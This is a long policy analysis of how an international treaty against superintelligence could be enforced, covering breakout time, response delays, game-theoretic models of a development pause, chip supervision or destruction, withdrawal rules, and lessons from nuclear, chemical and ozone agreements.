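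To close the gap, inspectors would have to know what people ask models to do. Companies already scan their users' requests for attempts to make weapons, and Scher thinks they could fairly easily scan for AI research too. Proving to a foreign inspector that the scan covers everything would be much harder, and users might disguise their requests. Alternatively, chips could run only approved models known to be poor at AI research, but nobody can yet reliably establish what a model is unable to do. Both measures extend monitoring to the content of private and government work, and the second also extends licensing from training a model to using one.

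As a fallback, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires owners to switch off their declared chips if the technical body cannot be confident that the chips are not being used for prohibited work. A country could therefore lose the use of its data centres without breaching the treaty, merely because monitoring had not kept up with the models. This might be the only safe rule for declared chips, but it doesn't cover hidden ones, which become more dangerous with every stronger model that someone releases or steals before the treaty takes effect.

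## Breakout time and the speed of response

Hidden or seized chips defeat a treaty only if the state using them can finish the forbidden work before others stop it. Breakout time is how long a state takes to reach the capability the treaty forbids after deciding to break the limits. The response window is the time others have to act effectively once a breakout begins.

Breakout time, originally a nuclear term, usually means how long a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) gives the common threshold as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran was two or three months from that amount before an interim deal in 2013. The full deal of 2015 extended the time to about a year by limiting Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium and its centrifuges, the machines that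 enrich it. Supporters valued the year because it gave other governments time to respond. After the United States left the deal, Iran exceeded the limits. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the time at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

An AI breakout depends on quantities similar to those in a nuclear breakout. Chips correspond to centrifuges, and a copy of a frontier model corresponds to a stock of uranium enriched to 20%, which has already had about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. If the forbidden capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP, a state with 80,000 H100s running at 40% efficiency needs a year to reach it, and a state with a million needs about a month. But nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs. If the true figure is 10²⁶ FLOP, the first state needs five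 weeks and the second needs three days.

The estimate for Iran also left more room for error, because former US officials thought it could take about a year to turn the uranium into a weapon. Unless Iran had done that work in parallel, a response that missed the breakout deadline might still have come before there was a bomb. There would be no similar delay with an AI model, which is ready to run once it is trained. The one-year breakout estimate was also too optimistic because it assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government thought secret ones more likely. An estimate based on registered chips would similarly overlook the use of secret ones.

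### Four delays

A response to a breakout works only if

detection + confirmation + decision + effect < breakout time.

Before a response can stop a project that breaches the treaty, someone has to notice the breach, confirm it, agree on what to do, and wait for the measure to work. The International Atomic Energy Agency's rule for the first step, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is that detection should take about as long as a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb components. An inspector who only just met that standard would find the components already finished, so a treaty that relies on a response needs much faster detection.

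Monitoring determines how long detection takes. Licensing can shorten confirmation, because any large training run without a permit is a breach, whatever its purpose. Sanctions, seizure and force differ in how long governments need to agree on them and how soon they work. The table gives invented but plausible delays, in days, for a breach at a declared data centre. The ten days for confirmation cover the five-day clarification period and 24-hour access rule in the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues, plus a few days of inspection.

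| Response | Detection | Confirmation | Decision | Effect | Total | In time for a 12-month breakout? | In time for a one-month breakout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade sanctions | 14 | 10 | 60 | 180 | 264 | Yes | No |
| Military strike | 14 | 10 | 21 | 7 | 52 | Yes | No |
| Remote shut-off | 14 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 28 | Yes | Barely |

If sanctions take about nine months to work, governments facing a 12-month breakout can try them first and still have three months left for stronger measures, but sanctions would work nearly eight months too late if breakout took only one month.

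Six months is an optimistic estimate of how long sanctions take to change a government's policy. Katzman and Kerr (2016), in *Iran Nuclear Agreement*, date the six powers' negotiations with Iran from 2006, and the deal came in July 2015. If a breach at a hidden site took six months to find, sanctions would miss even the 12-month deadline, but a strike would still meet it.

A strike misses the one-month deadline in the table, but governments could speed it up by deciding in advance and skipping confirmation. If they then needed three days to give the order, the total would fall to 24 days. But they would be bombing a data centre on an unconfirmed suspicion, and some suspicions would be wrong. The Arms Control Association warned of a similar pressure in the Iranian case, arguing that governments might use the breakout date to justify a strike, even though a state that could break out quickly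 may not intend to.

### Gan's model of a shrinking window

These calculations treat breakout time as fixed. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which it gets shorter even though nobody cheats. A leading country and a follower six months behind both stop making their models more capable, but continue safety research and keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader responds by resuming too. Gan assumes the leader must do so before the follower reaches the leader's frozen level, so

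response window = catch-up time − time needed to restart.

The follower advances partly by copying the leader and partly through its own research. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, its catch-up time would be

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. With *u* at 3.9 and *δ* at about 13%, the follower needs about 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

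In the full model, compute doubles every six months as chips accumulate. Gan assumes that four times the compute allows only twice as much research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore closes the same gap faster. The table shows how this raises the monitoring needed to deter cheating, measured as the rate at which inspectors would uncover a secret programme.

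| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Would both countries pay for this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The limit on what they would give up comes from assumed payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from a race and 3.2 from an unanswered breakout. A country that cheats therefore gets 1.0 if the other catches it in time and 3.2 if it escapes. Complying is at least as good as cheating if the chance of escaping is no more than (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 68%. With *m* findings a month over a window of *w* months, the chance of escaping is e^(−*mw*), so *mw* must be at least 0.383.

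Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from restraint, so *m* can be at most 0.0556. The shortest window that satisfies both conditions is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this window at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring.

| Change to the example | Cooperation holds until month |
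|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

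The pause in the example lasts 36 months. Cooperation does not break down at month 31.8, because by then a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the planned restart. For each month the leader needs to restart, the agreement is about four months shorter.

A follower that has as much compute as the leader, is still six months behind, and relies only on its own research catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which the two countries would pay for if monitoring cost half as much. This complicates Plan A, which lets rivals catch up before a five-year pause.

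Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose the payoffs and monitoring cost for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. Gan assumes that inspectors' findings are always true and public, and that the leader's own opportunity to cheat stays fixed at a 12-month window. If that window also shrank, cooperation could end at month 12.4. Gan also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in the same example a leader that waited out the whole pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses top experts. The more general result is that a growing stock of chips shortens the response window even while the visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same.

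The model is less useful for a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence altogether. Under the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still go undetected 68% of the time. Reducing that to 5% over a 12-month window would take 0.25 findings a month, four and a half times what either country would pay for. Restarting development requires no sanctions, seizure or force, but it leaves two countries racing.

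Gan finds that the threat to restart can fail if the danger is great enough. In the modeled scenario, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting than join one. Its threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and cooperation then holds from month 6.1 to 10.4. Governments that greatly fear superintelligence would need a response that stops the other project without starting a second one.

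### Destroying chips or keeping them under guard

A treaty can meet the deadline by speeding up the response or lengthening the breakout time. The surest way to lengthen breakout time is to destroy chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled existing chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. Partial destruction helps proportionately less. If the forbidden capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP, a state with a million H100s would have to give up 92% of them to lengthen its breakout time from one month to 12. Better algorithms would then erode the benefit, so destroying 90% of chips would gain the same one or two years as a tenfold improvement in detection.

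Destroying the chips gives up all their uses and makes any hidden chips more valuable. A secret stock of 100,000 H100s would be a small fraction of the world's computing power today, but it could be the largest anywhere if every declared chip were destroyed. Inspectors would also have to watch the destruction. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify that they are beyond repair, and bans salvaging parts without permission.

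Scher and colleagues prefer supervision, with guards and tamper-evident equipment at the declared data centres. This does little to lengthen the breakout, because a government that overpowers the guards has working chips the same day. It mainly shortens detection and confirmation, since a government can hardly seize a data centre without the inspectors noticing. If those two delays together fall to one day, the strike in the earlier table takes 29 days, just fast enough for a one-month breakout. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that allowing chips to exist makes breakout too quick, but are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough.

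Idling the chips is a compromise. A data centre that is switched off uses little power and gives off little heat, so inspectors can tell it is off without working out what its chips are doing. But the host government could switch it back on within days, unless someone had removed hard-to-replace parts and stored them abroad.

Plan A would put some new data centres abroad. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that if the deal collapsed, each could destroy the other's chips there without starting a world war. This would make it easier to decide to respond, and the response would take effect sooner. It also requires host countries willing to become targets.

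Limiting chip production keeps breakout time from shrinking as chips accumulate. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop falling if the chip stock stopped growing. States might accept production limits more readily than destruction because they would keep the chips they already have. Better protection against copying could help more at the start of a pause. Halving the rate of copying raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to only 13.3.

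A sensible treaty would probably stop the chip stock from growing, guard the existing chips, and destroy or idle enough of them that breakout would take longer than the response its members intend to use. If that response is a strike that takes 29 days, a state could keep about a million H100s if the forbidden capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP, but only 100,000 if it needs 10²⁶. Drafters who don't know which figure is right would have to plan for the lower one, so supervision alone is hard to justify for the countries with the most chips.

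### Withdrawal as a lawful breakout

A state can also break out without violating the treaty, by withdrawing from it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must remove every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and its advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory, or make them permanently inoperable under supervision. After leaving, it can face attack on the same terms as any other state outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues note that these provisions go further than the withdrawal rules they could readily find in earlier treaties.

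Finke recommends only four months' notice and does not require a withdrawing state to give up its chips. Scher and colleagues want time to stop the state that leaves, while Finke wants signatories to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider. In Finke's scenario, a country that never signed has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once would be free to train by the time the outsider was ready. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study Finke cites. The START nuclear treaty required six months and the Washington Naval Treaty two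 years.

Once a state gives notice of withdrawal, the other members know what is coming and need time only to decide on a response and for it to work. For sanctions, this takes 240 days on the earlier figures. A state that gives four months' notice and then needs one month to break out takes about 150 days in total, so sanctions come too late. With 12 months' notice, it takes about 395 days, which is long enough for sanctions to work. With four months' notice, the other members can therefore stop the state only through seizure or force. Finke's scheme includes neither and relies mainly on the damage a violation does to a state's reputation, which the state may avoid by withdrawing lawfully.

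The 12-month rule is hard to enforce. A government that has decided to race might give notice and then refuse to surrender its chips, or give no notice at all. The surrender clause then works only if other members are ready to take or destroy the chips. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its programme despite sanctions. The clause might also put states off joining. Finke argues that signatories want a plausible way out in case their assessment of AI changes, and are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. A clause that makes a great power scrap or export its data centres before leaving hardly meets that demand.

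When a treaty has an end date, all its members can lawfully break out at the same time. Finke proposes an agreement that ends after five years, with a possible two-year extension if the parties cannot agree on conditions for relaxing the limits. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected no extension could spend the last years preparing. If the treaty let them accumulate chips in the meantime, breakout would be fastest on the day the limits expired.

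## What past arms control shows about enforcement

A response to an AI breakout might have to succeed within a month. In the cases that writers on AI treaties cite as precedents, governments usually took years, even with good early evidence of a breach.

| Case | What others detected | Main power used | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Undeclared plutonium work, found by inspectors in 1992 | Sanctions | Over 13 years from a refused inspection to Resolution 1718 | North Korea has nuclear weapons |
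| Iraq | Secret nuclear and biological programmes, found after the 1991 Gulf War | Sanctions, disarmament under inspection, then bombing | Over 7 years from the first inspections to the bombing of December 1998 | Programmes suspended by 1996; no inspectors from 1998 to 2002; war in 2003 |
| Iran to 2018 | A secret enrichment plant, exposed in 2002 | Sanctions and the Stuxnet cyberattack | 4 years to the first UN sanctions, almost 13 to a deal | Enrichment limited until the United States left the deal |
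| Iran since 2018 | Enrichment close to weapons grade, reported by inspectors from 2021 | Force | 4 years to the strikes of June 2025 | Plants wrecked, uranium missing, no inspectors at the bombed sites |
| Syria's reactor | A hidden building, found by Israeli intelligence | Force | About 6 months | Reactor destroyed in 2007 without a war |
| Syria's chemical weapons | A sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013 | Threat of force, then surrender of the declared stock | 3 weeks to an agreement, 10 months to ship the chemicals out | Declared stock destroyed, but chemical attacks continued |
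| INF Treaty | A banned Russian missile, found by American intelligence | Withdrawal | 5 years from the public accusation | Treaty ended in 2019; Russia kept the missile |
| Montreal Protocol | Illegal emissions of a banned gas, found in air samples | Trade bans on outsiders; national policing of members' firms | About 6 years to expose the emissions, 1 or 2 to reverse them | Every UN member joined, and emissions fell again |

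### Evidence without a penalty

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that the first inspections in North Korea showed it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. American intelligence pointed the IAEA to undeclared sites, and in February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection, a rarely used right to visit places a state has not declared. North Korea refused. A month later it gave notice that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal took effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors, and the freeze lasted eight years.

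When that agreement collapsed, North Korea announced in January 2003 that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of the three-month notice period in 1993. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, as Finke notes, but this did not stop the programme. North Korea tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council passed Resolution 1718, which banned sales to North Korea of heavy weapons, luxury goods and anything useful for its nuclear and missile programmes. By then, more than 13 years had passed since the refused inspection. An AI treaty whose members waited for proof of a forbidden model would have the same problem. To act in time, members would have to treat a refused inspection as a breach in itself and agree on the penalty beforehand.

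The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Routine inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and flight-testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was good enough to catch the violation. But the treaty contained no penalty, and after five years of complaints the United States withdrew. Withdrawal freed it to build such missiles too, but also removed Russia's legal duty to give up the ones it had. Gan's model of an AI pause relies on the same response, in which the wronged state resumes what it had agreed to stop.

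### Sanctions, sabotage and strikes

Iran is the best case for sanctions. UN sanctions began in December 2006, and American and European restrictions on Iran's oil and banks later greatly increased the pressure. The 2015 deal, which aimed to keep Iran a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb, had unusually thorough monitoring. Inspectors watched uranium mines and centrifuge workshops as well as enrichment plants, and Iran needed approval through a UN channel to import a wide range of nuclear-related goods. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States still withdrew in 2018, and no one had the power to stop it.

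Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and went on expanding, so the attack delayed its nuclear program by months, or perhaps a year or two by generous estimates.

The strikes of June 2025 did far more damage and left inspectors knowing far less. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The bombing began that day, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's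 last estimate of that stock, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing started, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60% enrichment, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which after further enrichment could supply about ten weapons at 25 kilograms each.

UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025. A wider war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, but the 60 days allowed for a final agreement ran out on 17 August without one. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) quotes a senior Iranian security official as saying that Iran had not decided whether to leave the NPT. In November, members of parliament were debating withdrawal,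 according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that month that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

Bombing had also driven inspectors out of Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had powers there that only a defeated country would accept. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, report that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq kept obstructing inspections, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. The inspectors left just before the attack and stayed away for almost four years. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, mostly by assumption, that Iraq was still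 pursuing the weapons. The bombing had punished obstruction, but it had also stopped the inspections that might have corrected this mistake before the invasion of 2003.

Force worked better in Syria. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the desert. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor. Syria denied this and didn't retaliate. The target was in one place and not yet running, and Syria was weak.

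A secret AI project might offer such a target during its first training run. Once it has a trained model, it is more like Iran in 2025, because the model's parameters could go missing as Iran's uranium did. Someone could carry them out of a data centre on a few disks or send copies abroad before the missiles arrived. Scher and colleagues propose that an attacker stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ended, but nobody can certify this for Iran eighteen months after the first strikes.

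### Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The fastest disarmament in the table followed a threat of military force. After the sarin attack of August 2013, the United States prepared to strike Syria, and Russia persuaded its ally to give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country by June 2014, in the middle of a civil war. The threat probably worked because the demand was limited enough that President Assad could meet it and stay in power.

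Assad also held back part of his chemical weapons program. Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017, and American missile strikes that year and the next did not lead to a full accounting. Russia vetoed UN sanctions, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021. Members may also recommend "collective measures" or refer grave cases to the Security Council. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* argues that these powers barely count as enforcement. Inspectors gained much better access after Assad fell in December 2024, but no treaty body had brought about his fall.

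The Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest monitoring power is the challenge inspection, which any member may demand at a suspected site in another member state. The treaty organisation's executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. On the public record, no member has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. An accuser risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand in return. Members also found other ways to investigate Syria, including fact-finding missions that Syria had agreed to admit.

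The halt drafted by Scher and colleagues would use this procedure, which nobody has tried against a resisting state. Inspections would also be harder to start under their draft, because either the United States or China could block one on its own.

### Trade bans under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members banned CFC imports from non-members in 1990 and CFC exports to non-members in 1993. They also agreed to stop buying refrigerators and other products from non-members if those products contained the chemicals. A country that stayed out could therefore keep using CFCs but would lose most of its suppliers and customers. Every UN member eventually joined.

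It is hard to say how much the trade bans contributed to the Montreal Protocol's success. A fund also paid developing countries to convert their factories, and the chemical industry had substitutes ready or in development, so giving up CFCs mostly meant buying a different refrigerant. A state that gives up superintelligence has no such substitute, although supervised access to existing models might make up for part of the loss. The trade bans are a closer precedent for chips, because a few countries control the supply and most governments would rather have access to that supply than make their own chips.

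Companies also cheated on the Montreal Protocol. Production of the gas CFC-11 should have ended worldwide in 2010, but in 2018 scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. Further air measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again within a year or two. It is encouraging that a national government acted after scientists abroad detected the violation, but this depended on the gas drifting across borders and on the government having little to gain from protecting the producers.

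### Which treaties achieve their aims

Famous cases are a poor sample, so it helps to look at many treaties together. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reviewed 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. They found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, and that only those on trade and finance consistently worked.

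*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice associated with better results outside trade and finance, unlike procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to achieve less, perhaps because negotiators had weakened them until everyone could agree. Effects were larger at signing than at ratification or entry into force.

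These findings support the view that an AI treaty needs penalties, but the evidence is limited. The study defines enforcement as measures such as financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty body, so it provides no evidence on destroying chips or bombing data centres. It covers only treaties with more than two parties, which excludes the American-Soviet missile agreements, the nearest precedents for a deal between the United States and China. States may also accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are.

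Inspectors can still be useful despite the result for oversight, because a sanction for cheating depends on someone detecting it. The oversight result fits the North Korean case, in which inspectors found the discrepancy but could not make the government explain it. The result on forum size favours starting with a small group, as the American-Chinese halt does, though a small group still has to deal with everyone it left out.

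### Why states rarely agree to inspections

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so seldom limit their weapons, since a deal would save both sides the cost of an arms race. Part of their answer is that states fear cheating. A state could always dispel that fear by letting inspectors look everywhere, but inspectors who see enough to verify compliance may also learn how to attack the state they are inspecting.

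In their model, a state that might arm succeeds with probability *λ* in each period in which it tries. Trying costs it *k*, and success gains it *G* compared with being caught and punished. A deal saves the two sides *S* between them. If others detect an unfinished attempt with probability *τ*, and the discounting of future payoffs is ignored, a deal can hold only if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

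The left side is the most the cheat can lose, multiplied by the chance that others detect its arming, and the right side is its expected gain. Suppose *λ* is 10%, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. Others must then detect at least 44% of attempts if success is worth 60, and at least 89% if it is worth 100. A second condition sets an upper limit on openness, above which the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If that limit were 60% in this example, a deal would be possible at the lower value of success but not at the higher one.

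Inspections in Iraq illustrate the upper limit of enforcement. The CIA had agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The sites that inspectors most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. He blocked those visits even after he had suspended the weapons programmes, and American officials took his obstruction as proof of guilt.

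INF negotiators dealt with a similar problem by giving inspectors much narrower access than the United States first proposed. The United States had wanted inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Under the final treaty, a sensor at one Soviet missile factory showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

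Superintelligence would be so valuable that an AI treaty would need very good detection of violations. But data centres hold secrets that governments and companies badly want to keep, including model parameters, customers' data and sometimes military work. Counting chips or measuring a building's power use reveals little of this, but checking what the chips compute could reveal a lot. Tools that confirm compliance without exposing the computation would protect these secrets, as the sensor did at the missile factory. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector, though both sides would have to trust it not to leak.

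More hopefully, their model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would be possible however much a state could gain by arming. The other side would see the cheating at once and respond just as it would have without a deal. A state that had halted its own AI research could not quite do that, because it would first have to restart the research.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

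Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of a scarce material and visit the plants that process it. Baker finds that this accounting has worked well in declared nuclear plants. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under the standard NPT safeguards. An AI inspectorate could similarly keep accounts of chips and visit data centres, and the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the uranium one.

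The IAEA's standard safeguards missed undeclared nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. When the agency investigated these facilities, it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, except in Iraq, where it had special powers after the Gulf War. An AI agency would probably depend just as much on national intelligence agencies to find hidden chips, and only a few governments have good ones.

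After Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon, dozens of states accepted an Additional Protocol that lets the IAEA visit many more places at 24 hours' notice. Baker concludes that the main problems of verifying limits on large AI training runs could become no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. States would first need ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system that they can expand when they have the political will.

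The second preparation is harder for AI, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed to reach a given capability. Nuclear safeguards grew over decades. Changes that each country had to ratify took years longer than changes a majority could adopt, and they still don't apply everywhere. An AI treaty that needed a new round of ratification whenever algorithms improved would soon be out of date, so the original text has to include the power to tighten its limits.

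Inspectors also have less to measure with AI than with nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium scatters particles that a swab can pick up, and Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards, but nobody has a comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious problem for a treaty that depends on judging whether a model is dangerous, but less of one for a simple cap on compute, which was designed to avoid that judgment.

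Civilian use is the hardest difference to manage. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in an open dock and spies could count the hulls. They never agreed to limit aircraft, because a factory making airliners could soon switch to bombers. The largest data centres are hard to hide, like battleships, but they pose a similar problem to aircraft factories because the same chips can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next.

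Private firms own most of these chips. IAEA inspectors have long visited commercial power stations, but nuclear power was never as valuable to its leading firms, or as widely used across the economy, as AI already is. During the NPT negotiations, other countries feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and the nuclear-armed states eased this fear by accepting safeguards on their own commercial plants. The corresponding offer in an AI treaty would open the most advanced American and Chinese companies to inspection, and they would have far more to lose from a leak than the nuclear companies did.

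### The treaties nobody signed

A record of past treaties leaves out the agreements that states refused to make, such as the proposed interwar limits on aircraft and the Baruch Plan. If governments mostly sign agreements that they can verify easily, the good record of verification partly reflects which agreements they chose to sign. That makes it much weaker evidence of what inspectors could do under a treaty that had to cover hidden chips and secret research.

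States also tend to sign treaties that require what they already planned to do. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, in which the United States and Russia promised to reduce their deployed nuclear warheads, had no verification rules of its own, and its limits officially applied for a single day. According to Baker, American intelligence could not have verified Russian compliance with confidence on its own, but it expected Russia to comply because Russia could not easily afford to keep the weapons. High compliance with such a treaty is no evidence of how governments would behave under one that required them to give up the technology they most want.

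Successful cheating can also go unrecorded. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it by running a huge germ-weapons programme. Western governments learned the programme's full scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but those systems have faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. A system that missed 63% of attempts would still have a one-in-twenty chance of catching all three of three attempts.

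The bias can also run the other way, because cases where enforcement went badly, such as North Korea and Iraq, attract more attention than governments that quietly give up. South Korea pursued nuclear weapons in the 1970s and stopped after the United States, which guaranteed its defence, threatened to withdraw support. The threat worked without a Security Council resolution or an airstrike, but the United States could apply that pressure only because South Korea depended on American support.

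## Enforcing limits against great powers and small states

Neither the United States nor China depends on another state as South Korea did, so a treaty can set the same rules for them as for everyone else and still give other members far less power over them.

Suppose satellites find an unregistered warehouse that seems to hold AI chips. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, the American and Chinese members of the executive council could agree to inspect a warehouse in Portugal, and Portugal would have to let inspectors in. If the warehouse were in Nevada, the United States could block the inspection, because the council takes all such decisions by consensus. It could also block any later finding, call for sanctions or order to surrender the chips. China could do the same for a warehouse in Guizhou.

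American and Chinese inspectors could also each refuse Portugal's medium-sized training runs, but Portugal would have no say over American or Chinese ones. The two powers could amend the treaty for everybody by agreeing between themselves, while Portugal could only recommend changes.

Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects where developers build advanced AI and that a small council can decide quickly. They would let the council admit other states with significant power or special leverage over AI. Under the consensus rule, however, each new member would gain a veto over action against itself. A council of seven would represent more of the world, but nobody could inspect any of the seven without that member's consent.

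Great powers have disagreed before about how much inspection to accept. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed only in the number of on-site inspections. Washington wanted seven a year and Moscow offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from abroad.

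### Which powers still work

| Power | Over a small state | Over a great power |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Inspectors can demand entry, backed by both great powers' intelligence services | Inspectors need the government's continued consent, but its rival can still spy |
| Licensing | Either great power can refuse a training run | The rival can refuse, but the government can train anyway |
| Sanctions | Suppliers can cut off chips before the state has many | The state has a large stock, and can retaliate |
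| Seizure | Customs officers can stop shipments, and the state may surrender chips under pressure | Works only through a shut-off that the government cannot disable |
| Force | Militarily feasible if the state has no nuclear weapons or strong protector | Risks nuclear war |

The size of a country's chip stock explains much of the difference. At 40% efficiency, a small state with 5,000 H100s would need 16 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, so sanctions would have time to work. A great power with five million could do it in six days. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and China has a large stock and a growing chip industry. Both countries can also impose economic costs on whoever sanctions them. During their 2025 trade dispute, for example, China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, restricted their export.

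Some states are weak in one respect and strong in another. North Korea has a tiny economy and few AI chips, so an embargo could hold it back considerably, but its nuclear weapons make a strike very dangerous. The Netherlands has no nuclear weapons, but cutting off trade with it could deprive other countries of ASML's lithography machines. A great power may also protect a small state, as Russia protected Syria.

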